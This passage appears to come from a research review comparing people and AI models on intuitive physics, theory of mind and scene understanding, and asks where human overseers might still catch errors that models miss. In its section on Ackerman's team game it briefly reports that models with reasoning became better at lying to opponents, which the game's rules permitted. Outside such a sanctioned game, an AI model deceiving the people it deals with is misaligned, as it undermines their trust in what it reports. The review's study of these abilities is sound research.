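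People did worst on immutability with a moving camera, where they got about one clip in ten wrong. In some of these clips, the camera shows an object in a box, moves away and returns to show that the object has changed. This fits the infant research, in which the object system was poor at tracking which object was which. An overseer is probably less likely to notice a swapped object than a vanished one.

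The comparison between people and models was uneven. It scored models on their best run and people by majority vote, which hides individual mistakes. If three raters are each right 88% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 96% of the time, so a lone overseer might score closer to 90%. Each rater also saw all four versions of a scene, which may have made the impossible ones easier to spot. Raters also knew they were judging plausibility, whereas an overseer reviewing a video for some other reason may not be thinking about physics.

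Most vision-language models received only a sample of each clip's frames, but giving them more frames usually lowered their scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when it could answer yes or no than when it had to answer with a digit. None of the prompts or frame counts brought any model near the human score.

### Newer results on the same clips

Several groups tried other systems on IntPhys 2 in 2026, and most found little improvement. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a model that predicts how a scene will change, using a compact code learned from video, and then turns that prediction into pictures. Given two matched clips, the model picks the one whose sequence of changes it rates as more probable, and it was right 56.3% of the time.

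Probes did not find much more inside the models. Hristov and colleagues reached 57.9% with a probe on V-JEPA 2, and 54.8% when they counted only clips in their original colours. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probe scores between roughly 55% and 68% for three video generators and several other video models. The generators that Dai and colleagues studied held enough information to predict a collision but did not use it. On IntPhys 2, by contrast, much of the information seems to be missing, or at least stored in a form that a simple probe can't read.

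GEOPHYS, the specialised detector, is the exception. It passes each frame through an image-recognition network that was never trained on video, and tracks how the network's summary of the scene changes between frames. This summary follows a fairly smooth path in a normal clip but tends to jump or bend sharply in an impossible one. Internò and colleagues used four such networks, and each alone picked the impossible clip from a matched pair only 59% to 62% of the time. A majority vote raised accuracy to 77.5%, and using the answer from whichever network was most confident about each pair raised it to 93.3%.

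Four networks that are each right 60% of the time and err independently will include at least one right answer on about 97% of pairs, so a score this high is possible. But to reach it, a network with the right answer must almost always be the most confident, which is surprising for such weak networks. Another group should repeat the result before anyone relies on it. The score also depends on comparing two matched clips, and an overseer rarely has a physically possible version of the clip under review. When GEOPHYS ranked all the clips on one scale, the most-confident rule scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

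GEOPHYS also works differently from a person. In recordings from 16 adults, a brain signal that rises with the number of objects a person is tracking stayed high while an object was behind a screen. GEOPHYS's signal fell towards zero and rose only after objects reappeared. GEOPHYS also scores a clip the same whether it plays forwards or backwards, so it would miss spilled milk flowing back into a glass.

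| Date | System | How it judged | Score on the main set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | People | Rated single clips, majority of three | 96.4% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answered a question about each clip | 55.6% |
| 2025 | V-JEPA 2 | Prediction error | 57.5% |
| June 2026 | GEOPHYS, majority of four networks | Chose between matched clips | 77.5% |
| June 2026 | GEOPHYS, most confident network | Chose between matched clips | 93.3% |
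| July 2026 | PhiZero | Chose between matched clips | 56.3% |
| November 2026 | V-JEPA 2 with a trained probe | Classified clips from internal activations | 57.9% |

None of these results covers the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra caught most of the violations in Dai and colleagues' generated videos, so they would probably do better on IntPhys 2 than GPT-4o did. However, those videos showed different errors from the ones in IntPhys 2, such as a viewpoint moving through an obstacle. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* would be a fairly clean test, because the lab keeps the answers to the 344 harder clips private and models cannot have memorised them.

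### Has the amount changed?

Some physical errors involve nothing impossible. A robot might leave some liquid behind when it pours, and the model reporting on its work might write that all of it went in. To catch this, a checker has to notice that a quantity has changed.

Piaget studied the related ability to recognise that a quantity has *not* changed when only its appearance has, which he called *conservation*. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, turned his tasks into a test for models called ConservationBench, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML. It has 192 videos, 48 for each of four quantities:

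- *Number*: someone spreads out one of two equal rows of coins.
- *Length*: someone moves one of two equal straws.
- *Volume*: someone pours liquid into a glass of a different shape.
- *Size*: someone squashes or rolls a lump of playdough into a new shape.

Each video has a *matched control*, an almost identical video with the opposite correct answer. In the controls, someone also adds a coin, changes the length of an extendable straw, leaves some liquid in the first glass or keeps some playdough in their hand. For volume and size, a viewer has to watch the change happen, because the height of the liquid in a new glass doesn't show whether all of it was poured.

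Suppose that each of two rows has five coins. In the first video, someone spreads out the lower row. In the control, someone also adds a sixth coin to that row. For each video, the model must say whether the rows have the same number of coins in the final image, the upper row has more or the lower row has more.

A model that always answers "the same" gets only the first video right, and one that always picks the longer row gets only the control right. Both score 50%, well above the 33.3% expected from guessing, although neither can tell the two videos apart. Luo and colleagues therefore also calculated a strict score, which counts a pair only if the model gets both items right. Both of these models score zero on this measure, random guessing scores about 11% (a third of a third), and a model that counts the coins scores 100%. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026)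 describes another test, MVP, that scores pairs of very similar videos in the same way.

Luo and colleagues tested 112 vision-language models, whose average scores ranged from about 20% to 69%. Models that did better on the conserving videos tended to do worse on the controls (correlation −0.51), as one would expect if many of them were following one habit or the other. On strict pairs, 82 of the 112 scored under 10%, which is worse than guessing. The newest models tested date from 2025, and the table includes four of the strongest.

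| | Conserving videos | Controls | Average | Strict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 69.1% | 41.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 83.0% | 46.4% | 64.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 63.7% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 60.4% | 37.2% |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4% | 2.5% | 49.4% | 1.6% |

The last row shows why the controls matter. InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO, a very small model, almost always answered "the same". It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on the conserving videos, and its average put it 20th out of 112.

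The word "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong for the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 41% of pairs fully right, nearly four times the rate expected from guessing, but it missed more than half of the real changes, while people missed about 2%.

The human figure comes from only six people, who answered a subset of 864 questions. That is enough to show that attentive adults find the task easy, which decades of research on children also suggest. Luo and colleagues recruited seven people but dropped one whose answers fell to chance level over a run of questions, apparently from inattention. Dropping that person makes sense for measuring what people can do, but a real overseer's lapses would count, and they could matter more than any gap in understanding.

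Giving the models more frames did not reliably improve their scores, and asking them to describe what happened before answering lowered their scores on number and length. The number of parameters explained only 2% of the variation in scores on the conserving videos and 24% on the controls.

Luo and colleagues looked inside one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to see what happened when it overlooked a change. It put more weight on the first frame than when it noticed the change, and it was more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. If other models behave the same way, an organisation could not find these errors by having people check only the low-confidence answers.

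### Predicting what happens next

Other tests from 2026 ask models to predict an outcome. One scene in *WorldBench* (January 2026) shows a ball rolling down a ramp towards a solid block. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered about half of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 37%. These models, like those in ConservationBench, date from 2025.

Video generators can show their predictions instead of describing them. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) compares generated continuations with film of what really happened, for example when a rubber duck stands in the middle of a chain of falling dominoes. On a later version of this test, Shang and colleagues reported in July that PhiZero scored 41.2 and OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 26.5. In a clip from a third generator, a tennis ball hits a rubber duck and the duck doesn't move.

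Models' low scores on prediction tests do not by themselves show that people do better, because some of the tasks are hard for people too. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 3,300 questions about videos, and they require numerical answers that few people could give by eye. *TriPhysBench* (November 2026) let GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash search the web and run code before answering, so it measures calculation and research as well as sight.

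### Knowing the rule and noticing the exception

Models seem to know the relevant rules in words. Luo and colleagues gave 62 models the ConservationBench questions with blank white images in place of the videos. The models answered "the same" in 71% to 86% of cases, depending on the type of item. With the real videos, they got only about 60% of the conserving items right, so seeing the event made them less accurate on questions they could have answered from the rule alone.

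Stating the rule did not help the models. Twelve models received a definition of conservation before each question, and on the coin videos they got 86% of the conserving items right and 1% of the controls.

Adding a written description of each video only changed the models' default answers. They still tended to answer "the same" for coins and straws, but for liquid and playdough they nearly always answered that the amount had changed, so they got almost all of those items wrong when the amount had stayed the same. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in numerical physics, where models relied more on memorised knowledge than on the video.

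People therefore clearly did better than these models only on errors that depend on following a particular event. They kept track of objects that were out of view and noticed when a quantity had changed. There is no evidence that people are better at stating the physical rule, although Luo and colleagues inferred what the models knew from their answers and did not ask them to explain it. A model may correctly explain why poured liquid keeps its volume but fail to notice that some of it is left in the first glass. People's advantage may also disappear in simpler scenes. V-JEPA scored 98% on the original IntPhys, where objects were usually out of view for less time and artificial-looking screens made the task harder for people.

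## Do people read goals, beliefs and social situations better than models?

In written tests, the best language models now answer questions about people's beliefs and intentions about as well as adults do. People still seem to do better on some tasks with pictures and film, and on some tasks that require acting on what another person sees or knows. Models close much of the gap on the acting tasks if they reason step by step before they act. None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026.

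### Reading goals from movement

The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) is a set of intuitive psychology tests that both infants and machines can take. In its silent animations, simple shapes without eyes or limbs move around a grid. The observer first watches eight clips in which one shape, the "agent", behaves consistently, and then sees two endings, one expected and one unexpected. As in the rotating-screen and barrier experiments, the unexpected ending looks more like the earlier clips than the expected one does.

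Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues gave six of these tasks to 11-month-olds and collected 288 responses, about 48 per task (*Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*). They also tested three neural networks after training them on thousands of simpler clips of the same kind. In an earlier study, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues compared networks of the same three types with a program of their own (*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, 2022). The table sets the infants' results beside the model scores from that earlier study, which show how often a model rated the expected ending as more plausible (guessing scores 50%).

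| Task | Unexpected ending | Infants | Best of three networks | Program by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Agent goes to the object it used to ignore | Looked longer at it (p = 0.049) | 48% | 99.7% |
| Multi-agent | The original agent, not a newcomer, switches objects | Tended to look longer at the *expected* ending (p = 0.07) | 50% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | Agent switches objects though it can still reach the first | No difference | 82% | 99.7% |
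| Efficient agent | Agent that took direct routes makes a detour | Looked longer at it (p = 0.008) | 89% (both efficiency tasks) | 96% (both efficiency tasks) |
| Inefficient agent | None: an agent that always made detours may make another | No clear difference | as above | as above |
| Instrumental action | Agent fetches a key it no longer needs | No difference | 80% | 98.5% |

The networks got the most basic task wrong, a goal-directed task modeled on Woodward's reaching experiments. Their prediction error was larger when the agent went to its usual object in a new place than when it went to the other object in the old place. They had apparently learned to predict the agent's destination by location rather than by object.

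The data from Stojnic and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that infants understand agents comprehensively as rational and goal-directed. Infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in only two of the six tasks, narrowly in one, and had no reliable preference across all six. There are plausible explanations for the other tasks. In the multi-agent task, for example, the newcomer may have drawn attention because infants had never seen it before. But several of these explanations came after the results, as did those for the failed replications of other infant studies.

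Zhi-Xuan and colleagues got their high scores by writing the priors into the program. It assumes that every agent has preferences among objects and some level of efficiency, β, and that it chooses each move *a* with probability

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′))

Here Q(a) is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with move *a*, and the sum runs over all possible moves. Suppose a direct route costs 5 steps and a detour costs 7. An agent with β = 0 takes the detour half the time, compared with about 12% of the time for β = 1 and about 0.2% for β = 3. The program infers a high β after eight clips of direct movement, so a detour would be surprising, but it infers a low β after eight clips of needless detours, so another would not be.

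The program was given the positions of the objects and did not have to find them in the video. Its success shows that these priors are enough to solve the tasks, but not that a network couldn't learn them. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reports that later neural networks still had trouble attributing goals. Nobody seems to have published scores for the large vision-language models of 2026, so we can infer little about current systems from the benchmark.

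### From failed puzzles to adult scores

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Its standard test is the *false-belief task*, in which a character believes something the reader knows is untrue.

Suppose Ana finds a closed paper bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. To work this out, a reader has to keep Ana's belief separate from the facts. Now suppose the bag is transparent. Ana can see the popcorn, so she believes it contains popcorn, whatever the label says. The second story is a matched control for the first. A model that has only learned how such puzzles usually end will answer "chocolate" both times.

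*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Tomer Ullman made this change to the task in 2023. It was one of several small alterations that sharply reduced the scores of language models at the time. Ullman was responding to Michal Kosinski, who had reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, a score that *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares to a nine-year-old's. Kosinski later used stricter controls and forty new tasks, written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. GPT-4 solved 75% of those tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

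Later comparisons used adults. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), by James Strachan and colleagues, gave a broad set of tests to 1,907 people and two families of models. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did poorly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful because they don't know a relevant fact. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could make the inference but often didn't commit to it. LLaMA2, a weaker model from Meta, scored higher than people on the faux pas test, but probably only because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know. In signal detection terms, GPT-4's criterion was too strict and LLaMA2's was too lax, so neither score was a good measure of sensitivity.

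Harder written tests involve nested beliefs, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven new stories, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about plain facts. They collected 29,259 answers from people in the UK, each of whom judged one statement. On the mental-state statements, GPT-4's overall score did not differ significantly from people's, and GPT-4 did better than people on the most deeply nested ones, which involved six mental states.

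GPT-4 probably did better against a typical person than this comparison suggests, because the human answer, as in IntPhys 2, was a majority view. About fifty people judged each version of a statement. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and newer models should do at least as well.

Scores were lower on ToMBench, a broad collection of written theory of mind tasks, where GPT-4 was about ten points below people. However, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models found that larger ones were more sensitive to what characters know.

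Adults also make errors when judging what others believe. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom in which adults judged where a character who was mistaken about an object's location would search for it. Adults who knew where the object was overestimated the probability that the character would look there. An overseer who knows how a case turned out may make the same mistake and blame an AI agent or a colleague for not acting on information that nobody had at the time.

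### Does a correct answer show the ability?

Some researchers take adult-level scores as evidence that language models have acquired a theory of mind. Critics reply that answering a question about a belief is different from using it. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman pointed out in 2025 that part of the disagreement is over whether success requires a model only to behave as people do or also to reach its answers in the same way.

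Behaviour matters more to an overseer, and the most relevant criticism concerns it. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish *literal* theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, responding well to what they do. People who can predict someone's next move normally use the prediction, so asking them for one is a fair test. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume a language model will use its predictions in the same way.

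Their simplest example is a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who plays the same move for 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best reply is paper, which earns 1 point per round. Playing all three moves equally often earns 0 on average, so its *regret* (the shortfall from the best possible play) is 1 point per round. LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 97% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97, barely better than playing all three moves equally often. A simple program that tallied past rounds had a regret of 0.08.

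Telling a model its opponent's next move didn't fully solve the problem. LLaMA-3 70B still had a regret of 0.24. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, complicate the argument because they can play well without predicting well. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of just 0.07 against the same kind of opponent, although it predicted the opponent's move correctly only 64% of the time. Against an opponent who reacted to its previous move, its regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the simple program.

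Models do much better in newer studies. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 251 people and several language models played repeated games against computer opponents. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Players do well by predicting the employer and anticipating how the employer will react to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's average payoff was 0.55 and GPT-5's was 0.53, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.37, but 0.56 when prompted to predict the employer's choice first.

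In rock, paper, scissors, GPT-5 earned clearly more than people against every level of opponent. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. The conditions somewhat favoured the models, because people had three seconds to choose each move, while each prompt gave the model the full history of play. Even so, this result makes it hard to claim that language models in general can predict others but not adapt to them.

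How much the dispute matters to oversight depends on the AI's role. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind can be enough when an AI only supplies insights and a person makes the decisions. An AI checker that reads a transcript and flags a misunderstanding is close to that case, so scores on written tests are fairly good evidence about such a checker. The scores are weaker evidence about an AI agent that has to act among people.

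### Knowing what one doesn't know

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) presents a test that requires models to act on beliefs, including their own. The model plays a text game with a teammate, B, and two opponents, C and D. Players put objects into closed containers, move them around, and enter or leave the room. At the end of a turn, one player has to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns their team a point. Before that, the model can ask another player what is in a container or tell them, with a half-point penalty for either, or it can pass without a penalty.

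In one scenario, everyone is in the room when C puts an apple in the box. The model's character then leaves while the others stay, and the model will have to say what is in the box. Someone could have moved the apple in the meantime, so the model should ask B. GPT-5 asked B when it could reason first, but passed instead of asking when it had to act immediately.

Ackerman tested 28 language models released since May 2024 on ten versions each of 26 types of scenario. Always choosing the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50% in every condition. The table shows average results for the more capable models when they had to answer immediately. In the second column of scores, the models answered a direct question about the same kind of scenario. In the third, they read a list of what each player knew or believed, instead of the story, and then chose an action.

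| What the model had to track | Choosing an action | Answering a question | Choosing an action from a list of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53% | 62% | 92% |
| Whether its teammate knows | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| Whether its teammate is mistaken | 64% | 99.7% | 97% |

The last row supports Riemer and colleagues' distinction. The models could nearly always identify what a mistaken teammate believed, but they often failed to act on it. A common error was spending half a point to tell the teammate something the teammate already believed correctly. The same models chose well from the list, so they evidently understood the rules.

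The models did worst on their own knowledge, where most of them scored exactly 50%. Ackerman interprets this as a specific weakness in modelling themselves. However, the story describes the change that a mistaken teammate missed, but it can't describe a change that the model missed, because the model's character wasn't there to see it. The models may therefore have trouble allowing for events that nobody has told them about, no matter whose knowledge is in question. The list also removed that difficulty, since it reminded the model that things can happen while it is out of the room.

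With reasoning, the best models scored almost perfectly on all the tasks, including the one about their own knowledge. They also became better at lying to opponents, which the rules allowed, though the newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors. For the human baseline, Ackerman recruited only ten people, through online AI alignment groups. They did well on every task, which shows that attentive adults can play the game, but not how far ahead of the models a typical overseer would be.

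The same failure could easily occur in real work. An AI agent might read a shared document in the morning and, in the afternoon, overwrite changes a colleague has made since. A person could catch this by asking when the agent last checked the document, even without knowing the subject. This kind of question is probably most useful with fast, cheap agents that act with little reasoning.

### Pictures and film

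Studies from 2024 and 2025 that tested models on pictures had mixed results. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See*, found that models were good at recognising people's intentions but poor at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, asked four models open-ended questions about 30 images and found that the models often misread complex situations such as bullying and cheating. Smaller models sometimes named the right intention based on the wrong visual details. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, showed models the path an astronaut took across different terrains to reach a package. The models estimated how hard the astronaut found each terrain and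 how rewarding each package was, but their estimates were only weakly related to people's.

The best recent evidence is *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, August 2026), which tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on a version of the *Director Task*. A picture shows a small, a medium and a large block on a table, with a "director" on the far side. A partition hides the large block from the director, who says, "move the largest block to the right". The director must mean the medium block, the largest one the director can see. Choosing the hidden block is called an *egocentric error*.

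The models correctly reported which blocks the director could see in 71% of cases, but they moved the right block in only 12% and made the egocentric error in 78%. Seven of the nine never moved the right block, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. Poor visual perception can't explain the failures, because all seven models retested chose the right block at least 11 times out of 12 when the experimenters removed the partition or put the director on the model's side of the table. When the models had to report what the director could see before choosing, GPT-5.5 improved from 0 to 10 correct choices out of 12 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0 to 12, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.

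People are not very good at this task either. In earlier studies, adults' accuracy was about 44 points lower when they had to act on the director's view than when they only had to report it. The gap for the models was 59 points. In a version with real objects, adults reached for the object hidden from the director 24% of the time, and six-year-olds did so 52% of the time. The set-ups differed, so these figures allow only a rough comparison. Adults probably make fewer egocentric errors than most of these models did when answering immediately, but more than Gemini 3.0 Pro did.

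Zhang, Sun and colleagues also used a set of animations in which one triangle coaxes, mocks or tricks another. On a five-point scale of how much intention a description attributes to the triangles, typical adults average 4.3 and the models averaged 2.3. But the models saw each animation as a single image of 16 frames, and other AI models scored their descriptions, whereas human raters had scored people's. Reversing the order of the frames hardly changed the average score of the four models tested this way. These models seem to have made little use of the sequence of events, which lets a viewer tell coaxing from following.

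*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports a test in which people and models inferred what the wearer of a camera wanted to do, using real first-person video, sound and other context. People chose the right goal from several options 93% of the time, and the best model did so 84% of the time. When models had to come up with the goal themselves, their suggestions were relevant only 55% of the time. The 55% figure is closer to real use, because an overseer usually has no list of options either. These results date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the gap between people and models may have closed since.

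The medium explains only part of these differences. In both Ackerman's written game and the pictured Director Task, models could report another's view or belief but fail to act on it, and some did far better once they had first put the relevant viewpoint into words. Pictures and film add a difficulty, because a story often states who saw what, while a viewer has to work it out from positions, gaze and timing.

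### Which social errors would a person catch?

People probably have little or no advantage over strong models in checking written accounts of who knows what. If a character in a generated story acts on a secret that nobody told her, a current model should catch the error, as most adults would. In a long plot with several layers of deception, the model is likely to be more reliable than a tired reader. The same probably applies to negotiations and other strategic exchanges in text, at least when the model can reason first.

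People are more likely to help when an error depends on what someone could see or how an interaction unfolded. A household robot whose owner asks for a cup might fetch one the owner can't see from the sofa, when the owner meant a different one. A video summary might say that one child is following another when the second is being taunted. People may also notice sooner than models that an agent is relying on old information. The evidence for the robot and agent examples comes mainly from models that answered without reasoning, and the evidence for the video example is older or indirect.

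All of these tests gave the model a direct question or a choice of actions. None measured how often people and models flag social errors unprompted when both have the same rate of false alarms. The tests therefore suggest where people might have an edge, but do not establish that they have one. People's social intuitions also developed for reading other people, and can mislead an overseer who applies them to the AI system itself.

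## What do people infer from a scene at a glance that models do not?

People can often tell from a photograph whether another book would fit on a shelf, which customer will be served next or where a traveller has come from, although the photograph shows none of these directly. In a large October 2026 test of such inferences, people answered 93% of the questions correctly and the best model in the original study answered 54%. Unlike most of the research on intuitive physics and other minds, the test covered several of the strongest models of late 2026. However, it includes only questions whose answers people agreed on, so the human score is a poor guide to how well people read scenes in general.

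### From question to rubric

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, introduced the test (HSS for short), which the companies Scale AI and Elorian built together. It has 522 tasks, each with its own photograph (288 tasks) or silent video clip (234 tasks). They fall into four domains:

- *Time*: what happened before the scene, what is driving it, or what will happen next. One question asks what a fish will hit if it keeps swimming the way it is going.
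- *Space*: what fits, what is within reach, and what someone in the scene can see. One question asks whether a diver can see a fish that is behind him.
- *Social understanding*: what people want, believe and expect of each other. One question asks why someone stops running after a bus.
- *Context*: patterns and consequences that the scene implies. One question asks for the hidden label on a beaker, which a viewer can work out from the labels on its neighbours.

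Some of the space questions are about fit, such as whether a car could go between two parked ones. A similar question is whether two more white volumes would fit before a separator in a pictured row of law books. GPT-6 Astra answered that they wouldn't, because the last book almost touches the separator. The human-written reference answer is that they would, because there are gaps along the row and the books could stand more upright. Getting this right requires imagining the books pushed together as well as looking at the gap at the end.

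Models answer in their own words. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, compares each answer with the reference answer and a *rubric*, a list of facts that an answer must all include to pass. For example, one video shows a woman in a workshop taking objects from other workers, and the question asks why. According to the reference answer, she is inspecting their work by taking each piece, examining it and giving it back. GPT-6 Astra passed when it answered directly, because it mentioned that she handed the pieces back. When it worked as an agent with image tools, it called her an inspector or supervisor checking the pieces but didn't mention that she returned them. That answer failed because it met only half of the rubric.

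Many people would accept "she is checking their work" as a full answer to that question. Such cases can't explain most of the models' failures, though, since about 72% of the tasks require only one fact. Some single-fact tasks are strict too. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a painted landscape and asks from which side of the frame a traveller entered. The correct answer is the bottom edge, and three leading models were marked wrong for answering "the lower-left side".

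The judge never sees the picture, so it can't correct a mistaken reference answer. It does apply the rubrics consistently. When Guo and colleagues had judges from OpenAI and Google regrade five models, each pair of judges agreed on more than 95% of the answers, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

### Scores by domain

The table shows the share of tasks passed by people and by the best model from each of three companies in the original study, with every model at its highest tested reasoning setting.

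| Domain | Tasks | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 134 | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Space | 176 | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% | 37.5% |
| Social understanding | 110 | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| Context | 102 | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| All | 522 | 93.1% | 53.6% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

Most of the 25 models scored below 40%, and the weakest scored 21%, though newer models have generally done better. Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place on Scale Labs' leaderboard with 55.4%. Its score and GPT-6 Astra's each have a margin of error of about four points, so the two are effectively tied.

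GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also caught most of the impossible events in Dai and colleagues' generated videos. A model can therefore be good at detecting that a viewpoint has passed through a wall but unreliable at judging whether a book fits on a shelf.

Social understanding was the weakest domain for 21 of the 25 models. They averaged 24% on social questions and 34% in the other three domains. But people also did slightly worse on social questions, so the gap between people and GPT-6 Astra is only a little wider for them (43 points) than for space (41) or time (39). Video probably also lowered the models' social scores, since three quarters of the social tasks use it and 23 of the 25 models did worse on video than on photographs.

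When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the questions without the pictures and videos, its score fell to 6.6%. It passed only four tasks on all three attempts, and its successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers. For instance, it correctly stated that a rower had passed behind another boat, then gave the opposite answer on the next two attempts.

This control shows that the questions rarely give away their answers. It may still underestimate how much guessing adds to the normal scores, because the blind test included an instruction not to guess without enough information. The normal test has no such instruction, so a model that sees the picture but can't work out the answer can guess, and it will be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question.

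### Thinking longer and looking closer

Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased GPT-6 Astra's overall score by about 11 points, Claude Opus 5.5's by about 6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by about 3. The largest gain in any domain was GPT-6 Astra's 15.5 points on social understanding.

Guo and colleagues stress that more effort sometimes lowered scores. On questions about what had already happened, GPT-6 Astra fell from 64% to 50% when they raised its effort setting by one step. But there were only 50 of these questions, each attempted once, so the drop amounts to seven answers and could be partly chance. The broader finding, that even at full effort the best model in the study scored about 40 points below people, is more secure.

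More video frames also helped, though they did not in most of the tests of impossible events. GPT-6 Astra passed 34% of the video tasks with at most 10 frames per clip and 52% with up to 500. The other three models that Guo and colleagues tested this way gained 6 to 9 percentage points.

Image tools made the biggest difference for some models. On a subset of 388 tasks, Guo and colleagues ran four models inside coding agents, which let them crop, enlarge and measure images or extract extra video frames. Claude Opus 5 improved from 31% to 51%, Claude Fable 5.1 from 41% to 58%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 28% to 36%, and GPT-6 Astra from 54% to 59%. Claude Opus 5 with tools nearly matched GPT-6 Astra without them. An organisation that compares its staff with a model that answers in one pass, without such tools, may therefore overestimate what the staff add.

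In one clip, Claude Opus 5 was asked which rugby team had won. Without tools, it chose the wrong team because it read a kneeling player in white as defeated. With tools, it sampled more frames from the seconds after the final whistle, enlarged a small group of players and concluded that white had won. The reference answer is based on the same moment, when several players in white raise their arms.

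The tools barely reduced errors about depth, where a model treats two things that overlap in the picture as if they were lined up in space. Across the four models, these errors fell from 102 to 101, and missed cues from 154 to 110. One photograph shows a light bulb hanging above a bald man, and the question asks where the bulb would land if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered on all three attempts that it would land behind him. With tools, it measured the bulb's position precisely in the image, but not in the room. It then drew a vertical line down from the bulb and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. It noted that a bulb hanging half a metre further back would miss him, but dismissed the possibility.

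### Why the answers go wrong

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers from 24 models by their main cause:

- *Perception* (53%): the model misread something visible. It misidentified an object or person (20%), misjudged size or fit (12%), got wrong which way something was facing (12%) or mistook an overlap in the picture for alignment in space (9%).
- *Inference about what is not shown* (41%): the model missed the decisive cue (21%), or misread movement, a hidden quantity or someone's intentions.
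- *Reasoning* (5%): the model had the facts right and drew the wrong conclusion.

These proportions are uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose the labels based on the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and it's hard to tell from those whether a model misread the picture or read it correctly and then reasoned badly. The boundary between the first two groups is also debatable, because a missed cue is often visible in the picture. If missed cues counted as perception failures, that group would make up about three quarters of all failures.

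Much of the difficulty seems to lie in seeing the right thing, which is a problem for a test meant to measure what people infer *beyond* what a picture shows. The designers rejected any task that a sharp close-up would be enough to solve, but the gains from cropping and enlarging suggest that some remaining tasks still depend on a small or brief detail.

Even on questions about what someone thinks or wants, models failed mostly because they missed or misidentified something in the scene. They missed the decisive cue in 39% of failures and misidentified someone or something in another 22%, while they misread intentions or feelings in 23%. In one video from a theatre, a man approaches a couple because the woman has dropped her handkerchief. GPT-6 Astra first answered that he had noticed her looking at him through opera glasses. That motive was sensible, but it was based on the wrong event.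 The model found the handkerchief once it could search the video and enlarge the frames. These results fit the evidence that models understand other minds well when a written story states what happened.

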